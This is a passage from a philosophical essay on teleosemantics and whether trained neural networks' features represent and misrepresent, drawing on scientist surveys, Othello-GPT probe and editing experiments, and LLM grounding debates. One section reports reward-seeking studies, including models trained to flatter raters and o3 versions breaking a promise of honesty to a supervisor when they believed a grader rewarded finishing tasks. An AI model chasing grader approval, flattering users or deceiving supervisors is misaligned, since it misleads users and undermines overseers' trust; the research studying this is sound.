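Requiring a consumer also rules out much of what researchers call representation. Baker and colleagues describe a common method of testing whether a simple calculation can recover some fact from brain activity. A rat's brain activity might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that the rat never uses. Some researchers would still call this activity a representation, but on a consumer-based theory it isn't one unless some system has the function of using it.

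Ramsey's demand may require more than that a signal have a consumer. The frog's signal has one, but it might only be a link in a chain from the fly to the tongue, as the switch in an automatic headlight links darkness to the lamp. Brain states that mirror the layout of a maze are a clearer case of representation, because a rat planning a route relies on them in place of the maze, as we would expect it to use a representation. A defender of teleosemantics could therefore accept Ramsey's demand, treat maps as the central cases, and leave open whether the frog's signal is a representation.

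### What scientists are willing to call a representation

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation". Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read about four imaginary experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with six descriptions of the brain activity, which were that it represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, responded to it, processed it, and carried information about it.

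| What the experiments compared or described | What the survey found about "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | No sign that it mattered |
| A response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the response was to faces only; the difference for neuroscientists was not significant |
| A response that merely correlated with faces, or one that a larger network also used | No sign that it mattered |
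| An area for faces that responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

A very large majority of participants agreed that cognition involves representations. The scientists readily accepted that the brain activity in these experiments responded to the stimulus, but on average they were neutral or uncertain about whether it represented anything. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, and that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. In their 2024 precis of the study, they consider reforming the concept, eliminating it, or learning to live with its imprecision. They concede that participants may have avoided the word "misrepresents" out of caution, because the participants knew too little about what the brain area was doing.

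In a 2023 commentary on the survey, Richmond objects that sorting things into categories is only one use of a concept. For example, scientists study misinformation with models of how viruses spread, although nobody thinks misinformation is a virus. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends the criticism and suggests giving groups of scientists different concepts, then measuring how well they perform a scientific task. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, regard the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress, not a defect.

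The experiment described only a causal-role function and didn't test whether a history of selection would have made a difference, so the finding about the larger network doesn't show that theories based on function are wrong. Hesitation about a word also doesn't show that brains lack content, since most teleosemantic theories aim to describe the nature of content, not the everyday or scientific use of a term. But the survey weakens one kind of argument within teleosemantics. Neander and Withrington both appeal to the contents that scientists attribute when they explain perception or behaviour. If many scientists are unsure whether a response to faces represents faces, their descriptions are a less reliable guide to what a frog's neurons represent.

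### Whether the theory presupposes representation

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu considers the question urgent because large language models perform well, though it is unclear whether they have gone through this change. The representations Wu has in mind are directed at something, are used by the system in ways that depend on what they are about, and can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement.

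Wu argues that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain representational states using concepts that apply only to systems that already represent things. In Dretske's theory, for example, a state acquires its function during learning, but Wu objects that the learner must already have the right causal and functional organisation.

Wu distinguishes this problem from the question of what determines a state's content, and doesn't argue that existing theories answer that question wrongly. The argument therefore doesn't affect the dispute over "fly" and "food". It could affect what teleosemantics implies about why a state counts as a representation at all, but only if the organisation that the theory takes for granted already involves content. That organisation doesn't seem to involve content in the rat that learned to press a lever, because before training the rat's tone-state merely correlated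 with the tone.

The urn model of signalling also starts without content, although it assumes that one player can observe the state of the world and the other can act. Biologists still have to explain how organisms came to have parts that sense, act and learn, but they can try to do so without assuming that those parts represented anything.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong by the system's own standard can mean two things. If it means only that the standard must not come from an observer, selected functions can provide it, since the history of the frog's visual system doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. If it means that the system must be able to detect its own mistakes, Millikan's and Neander's theories don't explain how such a system arises, but they also don't require this ability for content. A frog's signal can be false even if nothing in the frog detects the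 error.

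## What the features of trained neural networks represent

An artificial neural network has no ancestors, but training gives it a history of successes and failures, which some philosophers think is enough to give its internal states selected functions. A network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, called weights. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are their activations. Researchers often find that a pattern of activations correlates with something recognisable in the input, such as a colour or the name of a city. They call such a pattern a feature and treat it as a unit of representation. Teleosemantics might explain what a feature represents if training can give it a function, as natural selection gave one to the frog's signal.

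### Gradient descent as selection

Training usually starts from random weights. A computer sums up the network's errors on some examples in a number called the loss, *L*, and then changes every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* → *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. This procedure is called gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a similar rule changes the weights in the direction that raises a reward.

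Suppose a network should output 1 for pictures of cats and −1 for other pictures. A feature with activation *f* is connected to the output with weight *a*, so the output is *af*. If the correct output is *t* and the loss is (*t* − *af*)²/2, each picture changes the weight by η(*t* − *af*)*f*. Let *a* be 0.2 and the learning rate η be 0.1. If the feature is fully active (*f* = 1) for a cat, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If it is fully active for a dog, the weight falls by 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. In the long run, the weight stays positive only if the feature is active for cats more often than for other things. The connection exists because the feature's activity correlated with cats, much as the trained rat presses the lever because its tone-state correlated with food.

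In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce errors are more likely to last. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent changes weights in a useful direction, but they think this difference doesn't matter for teleosemantics. That seems right, since a trait's function depends on why it lasted, not on how it first arose.

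A more important difference from natural selection is that gradient descent works on a single network. The frogs whose signals helped them catch flies had real rivals that caught fewer. A gradient only gives how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different, and no network with that different weight needs to exist. Garson's theory requires rivals, but the network's own connections might be rivals to each other. If two features are both active for cats, strengthening the connection from one leaves less error to strengthen the connection from the other, so each connection affects the other's chances of being strengthened, as competing synapses do. Reinforcement learning is even closer to conditioning, because the system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

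Shea's theory requires only that feedback stabilised an outcome, with no need for competition between rival variants, and gradient descent stabilises outcomes in this way. This seems the better answer, because selected functions are supposed to explain why something is there, and a feature's past effect on the loss can explain that. But not everything in a trained network has a function. A feature might persist as a side effect, as the weight of a polar bear's coat is a side effect of its warmth, so we need evidence that using the feature lowered the loss before we assign it a function.

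### Predicting text

If training does confer functions, a feature's content depends on what counted as success. For language models, success at first means predicting text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to a simple case, word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a network uses to encode words. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk with the same title, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other.

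Mallory concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, and that they describe the contexts a word appears in. The embedding of "nectar" would then represent that the word tends to occur near words like "bee" and "flower", and nothing about nectar itself. This fits Millikan's procedure, because the rest of the network uses the embedding to predict neighbouring words, and succeeds when the word has those neighbours. Mallory also finds something like a mapping rule, since changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent.

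Large language models predict the next word or part of a word in a text, and keeping track of what the text is about might help them do it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that text prediction can therefore sometimes select for states that represent the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network that represents the situation doesn't have to memorise every description of it.

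Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers could work out from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Other researchers changed the activations so that a piece belonging to one player was encoded as belonging to the other, and the network then predicted moves that suited the altered board.

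This shows that the network uses the feature, and that matching the board helps it predict legal moves. But the list of moves determines the position completely, so whenever the feature matches the board it also matches a fact about the list. A computer can generate such lists without anyone playing on a board. "This square is mine" is a much simpler description of the feature's content than the equivalent statement about the moves, but past success doesn't favour either description. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves regard games as a special case because the rules are so strict, and they make only a tentative claim about text prediction in general.

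Similar doubts arise about colours. In some models trained only on text, the activations for colour words are structured somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that this could be a side effect, because the ways people use colour words may mirror the colours and the network may depend only on that usage. Following Shea, Williams holds that such a correspondence provides content only if the network exploits it, meaning that the network's processing is sensitive to the relations among its activations and its success depends on how well those relations match relations in the world.

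Some models seem to process relations of this kind. Merullo and colleagues took the change in activation that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to a model's activations for other countries. This often made the model more likely to name those countries' capitals, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Whether a model's success depends on the world is harder to establish, because the answer varies with the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds if its task is to predict text, because most people would still write that, but it fails if its task is to give true answers.

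Even a model that only predicts text might represent the real capitals as an intermediate step. For example, it could imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the right answer and changing it. Williams suggests testing this by altering a model's activations to match either the facts or common word patterns more closely. The two can differ, since people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If matching the facts improves the model's predictions more, the model is probably exploiting the facts.

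Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they shifted two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real location, which made the models worse at naming the city's country. But they judged the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text, and they didn't try shifting activations away from values that matched word patterns. The result therefore shows that the models use these activations, but not that they exploit the match with geography.

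### Learning from human judgements

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about fine-tuning. If people prefer accurate answers, fine-tuning strengthens internal states that help the model give them. Those states then have the function of carrying information about the relevant facts, even if they sometimes fail to do so. Williams agrees that fine-tuning can make giving true answers part of a model's task, because the truth of earlier answers helped cause the model to keep giving answers of that kind.

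The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too minor to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since earlier training gives models most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model capable is a separate question from what gives its states content, since simple organisms can have states with content. This answers the objection but has an odd consequence, which they accept. A model trained only to predict text would lack any contents that depend on fine-tuning, even if it happened to end up with exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned model. We could discover the difference only by finding out how the two models were trained, not by examining their networks.

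*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes that fine-tuning gives models content about the world. It argues that after training on text prediction, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of answers. People can only reward what they believe to be accurate, so fine-tuning would reward a feature that matched a widespread false belief more than one that matched the fact.

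Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that gradient descent involves genuine selection, but objects that a language model's connection with the world derives from that of its raters. A frog's own survival depends on whether it catches flies, whereas a language model has no experience of the world and is trained to produce text that satisfies people who do have it.

Part of this objection is that somebody else supplies the standard of success, but that doesn't seem to prevent content. A dog can come to represent explosives even though its handler supplies the standard by rewarding it for finding them. But the dog smells the explosives, whereas a model trained only on text has never been directly affected by the fires it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model with people who have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others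 have told them about it. Cojocariu would answer that these people have experience of other things, which the model lacks.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" changes as they adapt to the planet, but the model still recommends a walk outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text and not with the world. On a teleosemantic theory, however, a state can keep its content when its surroundings change. The vervets on the island without eagles still represented eagles, and the model's advice might simply be false on Mars.

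Cojocariu's strongest point is that training selects for text that satisfies raters. Whether this gives a feature content about the facts depends on how raters make mistakes.

### A rater who likes flattery

Suppose a model drafts an answer to each of 100 questions, and a feature determines whether it gives the answer or says that it doesn't know. A rater approves all 50 true drafts and also 20 false ones that flatter the user, but would reject the other 30. The reward is 1 for an answer that the rater approves, −1 for one that the rater rejects, and 0 for saying "I don't know". The total depends on when the feature is active:

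| When the feature is active | True answers given | Flattering false answers | Other false answers | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the draft is true | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| When the rater would approve | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Always | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If the network can detect flattery, training will favour the feature that tracks approval. On a consumer-based theory, the feature's consumer is the part of the network that produces the answer. Truth explains only 50 of the consumer's 70 successes. The other 20 occur because the rater regularly rewards flattery, so they are not lucky accidents like a bee finding nectar after following a mistaken dance. The condition that explains all 70 is that the rater will approve, so the theory supports "this will be approved" as the content. The feature is then accurate even when it leads the model to give a flattering false answer.

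"True or flattering" would fit the same 70 drafts, but approval explains why both the true and the flattering drafts earned a reward. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a network represents may not match human concepts. A feature like this would be a mild example.

When the rater's mistakes are random, by contrast, no available state does better than one that follows the truth. Suppose that 50 drafts are true and 50 false, and that the rater gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, with nothing in the question or the draft to indicate when. A feature that is active only for true drafts gets 45 approvals and 5 rejections, for a total of 40. Each false answer given or true answer withheld would lower that total by 0.8 on average. A feature that matched every verdict would score 50, but the network cannot compute one without information that predicts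 the rater's mistakes.

"Will be approved" is still a possible content in this case, since approval brings the reward. Millikan could exclude it for the same reason she excluded "healthy food" from the content of the frog's signal. The frog's eye receives no information about whether a fly is infected, and the network likewise receives none about whether the rater will make a mistake. At most, the network can distinguish true drafts from false ones. If it can only recognise what most people write, training may select for that instead.

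Neander's informational theory also limits what the feature can represent, because it requires that the represented condition be able to cause the state. The rater's approval comes after the flattery-sensitive feature activates, so it cannot cause the activation. The feature must be responding to something already present, such as the draft's agreement with the user's opinions. Neander designed the theory for sensory states, but the same restriction would favour contents about the question and the draft over content about the rater's verdict.

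A looser requirement, that a state make what it represents more probable, would not determine whether the flattery-sensitive feature represents truth or approval. When the feature is active, the probability of approval is 100 per cent and the probability of truth is 50/70, or about 71 per cent. When it is inactive, both probabilities are zero. The feature therefore carries information about both, and we need to consider the consumer's success to choose between them.

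Whether the feature represents future approval or agreement with the user matters if a new rater dislikes flattery. At first, the feature will still be active for flattering drafts. It will often be wrong if it represents approval, but as accurate as before if it represents agreement. The first description can be used to explain why the model's answers stop earning rewards, and the second to predict which answers it will give.

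*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases functions on people's intentions instead of on training. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, and a part of the network has the function of doing whatever helps the chatbot answer them. The developers don't need to know what the part does. Minerals in ancient Roman concrete form tiny plates that resist fractures in seawater, and on this view that is their function, although the Romans knew nothing about the plates.

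If a feature's function depends on what people intend the deployed network to do, a feature that helps a chatbot answer truthfully by marking true drafts would be wrong when it is active for a flattering falsehood. This matches what the developers want to know, but training better explains why the feature is active for flattery. The theory also implies that identical networks could represent different things in a reference service and in an app meant to cheer people up. Because it appeals to intentions, which already have content, the theory can explain content in artefacts but not where content comes from in the first place.

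### Evidence from systems trained on rewards

Real systems do learn to follow things their developers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from 2022, in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end.

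Running right had earned rewards in training because the coin was always at the end of the level. On a consumer-based theory, the state that sends the agent to the right might represent the coin as being at the end, which is false once the coin has moved. On an informational theory, the state might represent only the end of the level, which would still be accurate. Training couldn't separate the coin from the end because they always occurred together, as flies and small, dark, moving things do in Fodor's example. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents did better if the coin was placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. In those levels, an agent with a state that tracked the coin would have earned more reward than one with a state that tracked the end.

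The CoinRun result concerns behaviour, but in 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found features that guide an agent's plans in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had learned by reinforcement, without a built-in model for simulating its moves. The researchers could predict from its activations the direction from which it would later step onto each square, and the direction in which it would push a box off that square. When they altered these features, the agent followed the altered plan.

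The last step shows that the agent uses the features and doesn't merely contain information about its future moves. A consumer-based theory can treat them as pushmi-pullyu representations, like an intention to travel tomorrow. A feature that stands for pushing a box left both predicts the push and helps bring it about. Using the feature earned rewards when the planned pushes led boxes to their targets. If a wall blocks the box, the agent has failed to carry out the plan and the prediction is false.

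Højmark and colleagues tested whether language models do what they believe a grader will reward. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including articles and company memos, because a model told directly what the grader rewards might recognise the test and behave differently. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

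Giving the leadership the opposite preference was important because, in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others shared it. A model that followed the grader's supposed preference might then have been trying to please its developers.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model could complete its work only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. It broke the promise at these rates:

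| Version of o3 | If the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | If the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more strongly on average, though the trend varied between tests. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. The researchers also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Swapping the preferences changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the exploit-trained version's by 86.

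These results support the idea behind the rater example, that training on rewards can make a system sensitive to what the grader wants even when the developers want something else. They don't identify the feature responsible, or show that models represent approval instead of truth when they answer factual questions. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is the kind of evidence a consumer-based theory needs, because it suggests that using the feature increased the model's reward.

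The beliefs that the documents instilled are a harder case. The models had never earned a reward by acting on them, so these beliefs can't get their content from their own past success. Millikan's account of new bee dances suggests another source. Reinforcement learning may have established a general way of using states about graders' preferences, and a new state of this kind could get its content from the same mapping rule as earlier ones. The later version of o3 would then misrepresent the grader's preferences whenever it relied on the invented documents.

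## How to tell when a network feature misrepresents

When a language model relies on a false document about its grader, the error is easy to identify because the researchers wrote the document. Usually a researcher first has to work out what a feature represents, and a mistake at that stage can make an accurate feature look like a misrepresentation.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used probes in the first study of Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A probe that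 was itself a small neural network read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

Training made information about the board much easier to read from the activations, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that learns the rules during its own training, recovers the list of moves from the activations, and works out the board from them. In that case, the network might contain only a record of the moves. A probe can also find a match by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a given property grows as models get larger.

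### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use:* the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

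A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher edits the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while leaving other information as intact as possible. If the network uses the information, it should then make errors related to that property. Suppose a language model gives "is" a 99 per cent chance of following "the man with the children", and "are" a 1 per cent chance. If the edit makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model switches to "was", the edit has probably disturbed something else.

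A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because an internal state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Harding recommends checking each edit with several probes, since any single probe may not decode the activations the way the rest of the network does.

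Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires information and a causal role in behaviour, but leaves out misrepresentation. Yetman argues that representation should not be tied to success, because a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone who always reads it with the compass reversed reliably gets lost. Teleosemantics can accept this example, since it ties content to past successes rather than to the outcome of the current use. But Yetman leaves open how content is determined, so we can't use these conditions to tell when a state is false.

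*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for belief-like states. Roughly, the state should usually match the truth (accuracy), treat logically related sentences consistently (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). These requirements are useful, but a state that tracks what most people would say could meet them all if most people would be right about every sentence tested.

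### Adding the training history

Harding takes the network's task as given and means the criteria to suit many theories of content. Teleosemantics also asks why the network uses the state, which depends on how it was trained. Combining the two gives a test with five steps:

1. State the candidate content and its main rivals.
2. Check that using the feature lowered the loss or raised the reward in training, and that the candidate condition explains why.
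3. Find inputs for which the feature is active but the condition does not hold.
4. Check whether the network's later behaviour suits the condition or the true input.
5. Edit the feature, changing as little else as possible, and see whether behaviour changes as the candidate content predicts.

Suppose it is Black's turn in a game of Othello, with black discs on B4 and C4 and D4 empty. A feature that is normally active when C4 holds an opponent's disc is active now, although the disc is Black's own. If C4 held a white disc, Black could trap it by playing at D4. So if the feature misrepresents C4 and the network uses it, the network should treat D4 as a legal move even though it isn't. Correcting the feature should make D4 less probable, without much effect on moves that don't depend on C4.

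### The Othello experiments

Li and colleagues created errors like this deliberately. In 1,000 positions, they edited the activations until a probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. These mismatches averaged 2.68 per position before the edits and 0.12 after, so the network's predictions now fit the altered board rather than the actual game.

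An error can be genuine even if a researcher causes it, because on a consumer-based theory a state can be false however it came about.

The features' training history is less certain. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves, so the earlier layers would be the producer and the later ones the consumer. The network trained on 20 million random games, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, so an accurate internal board would have helped it succeed. But the edits show only that the finished network uses the board. It is reasonable to infer that training preserved the features because they helped the network succeed, and repeating the edits on copies saved during training would test this.

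Rival contents, such as a fact about the list of moves, are also hard to rule out. Li and colleagues edited another 1,000 positions into boards that legal play could never reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No list of legal moves leads to such a board, so the later layers seem to work even when the state matches no possible game. But each square's feature could still represent a fact about the moves, since some legal game would leave that one square black. Training included no impossible boards, so past success doesn't show which content the feature has.

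Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide evidence for another rival, the set of legal next moves. They trained networks further on small datasets that gave each board a random label, then tested whether the networks gave the same answer for different lists of moves leading to the same board. The networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the board itself. The test examines how networks learn a new task, so it doesn't contradict the edits, but it suggests that an accurate probe for the board can overstate how much the network relies on the whole board.

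### Four explanations for one illegal move

Suppose the network predicts D4 in the example above. A false feature is only one possible explanation:

| What has happened | State of the C4 feature | What edits would show |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is false | Active for an opponent's disc, though the disc is Black's | Correcting it makes D4 less probable |
| The researcher's label is wrong | Accurate, but about something else | Predictions change in a way that fits another label |
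| Later processing ignores a correct feature | Accurate | Predictions stay the same |
| The output departs from a correct internal state | Accurate and in use | Predictions change as expected, but D4 can still occur when the feature is correct |

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report, describes a false feature that appears partway through the network's processing. The network seems to compute who owns each disc by adding up many local rules. One rule is that if someone has played at A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. When B4 actually belongs to the player whose turn it is, the internal board is wrong for longer than usual, until later layers correct it. A researcher who looked only at the final prediction would miss the error.

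The best example of a wrong label comes from research on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were poor at identifying black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were right about 75 per cent of the time when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but up to 99.6 per cent of the time when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. If a researcher labelled the "mine" feature "black", the feature would seem correct on Black's turns and wrong about every disc on White's turns, even though it accurately tracked the current player's discs throughout.

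The network's use of the feature also supports the new labels. One rule for trapping discs works for both players if the discs are sorted into "mine" and "yours", but sorting them into black and white would require a separate rule for each player. When Nanda and colleagues used the new labels to edit the activations, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per position.

Tools that describe activations automatically can also introduce wrong labels. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to each neuron in Othello-GPT and turns the tree into a logical rule about the board. Such a rule can accurately describe when a neuron is active without showing what the network uses the neuron for. The 2024 report describes neurons that respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers made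 the move 1.5 per cent less probable on average. Switching them off in the last layer made it 15 per cent more probable, so those neurons normally lower the move's probability, perhaps to stop the network from favouring one legal move over the others. The label "this move is legal" describes what both groups respond to, but not how they affect the move's probability. Descriptions in ordinary words have the same limitation, and it is easy to mistake an inaccurate description of a correct feature for a false feature.

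Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found signs that chess networks do not use correct features. They played against the networks using legal moves chosen to make a probe decode the board as inaccurately as possible. If the networks relied on the decoded board, most of their illegal moves should have been legal on it. But in networks trained on the largest sets of games, only 2 to 19 per cent were. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays little causal role in most of their networks. However, their probe read only the final layer, so a board representation could have influenced the moves in earlier layers.

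Othello-GPT may rely only partly on its board representation to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board can be read, so the complete board can't have produced those predictions. Yet editing the board still changed predictions late in the game, leaving only 0.11 errors per position, so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

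Finally, an output can be wrong even when the feature is correct and in use. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves stays low but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. A program that samples moves from these probabilities will sometimes choose an illegal one, even if the internal board is perfect.

### Which successes set the standard

For an animal, Normal conditions are those that explain the past successes that led to selection. For a network, several kinds of past success may be candidates because, as Harding points out, language models go through training stages with different objectives. Which kind we use can determine whether a feature is false on an unfamiliar input.

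Suppose an Othello network first learns to predict random legal games and then earns rewards for winning. Its developers release it in an app that teaches beginners the rules. The network has a feature for each square. In the first stage, an active feature helps the network predict moves when the player can legally move to that square. In the second stage, later layers use the same features to choose moves, and the network earns rewards when the active squares are good places to play. In every training game, legal corner moves were good moves. A beginner then sets up an unusual position in which a corner move is legal but loses the game, and that corner's feature is active.

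| Source of the standard | What the feature represents | Is it correct here? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting random games | A legal move | Yes |
| Rewarded games | A good move | No |
| Use in the app | A legal move | Yes |

The whole training set is too broad a standard because it includes examples where using the feature made the network's predictions worse. Only the examples where using it helped can explain why training preserved it. To choose between the two training stages, we could compare copies of the network saved before and after the second stage. If the rewards changed how later layers use the feature, the rewarded games better explain its present use; otherwise, the first stage does. A similar choice arises with penguins' flippers, where recent selection seems more relevant than ancient selection for flight.

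Deployment is usually the weakest candidate for the source of a feature's function, because running a network doesn't normally change its weights. Success in deployment can't explain why the feature is there unless developers use the results to retrain the network or to choose which version to keep. Harding notes that selection also works on populations of models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use. Theories that base functions on people's intentions would treat deployment as more important.

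Networks differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. On test games with all four openings, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. But Cao and colleagues report that a network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both lead to the same board.

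Balogh and Jelasity found a larger effect in a chess network trained on 16 million human games. Their strongest adversary, which always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply, forced an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games that began with familiar openings. It did so in 86 per cent of games that began with 30 random legal moves by each side.

If the internal board is wrong in such games, a consumer-based theory gives us a reason to call its features false after an unfamiliar opening, even though nothing in the network is damaged. Who owned a square helps explain why the predicted moves were legal in training, whereas the familiar opening explains only why the feature matched the square. This is a reason to give the feature the content "this square is mine" rather than the narrower "this square is mine, provided the opening is familiar". But illegal moves alone don't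 show that the internal board is wrong. We can test this by correcting the board. If the network then predicts legal moves, the features were false; otherwise, the fault was probably in another part of the network.
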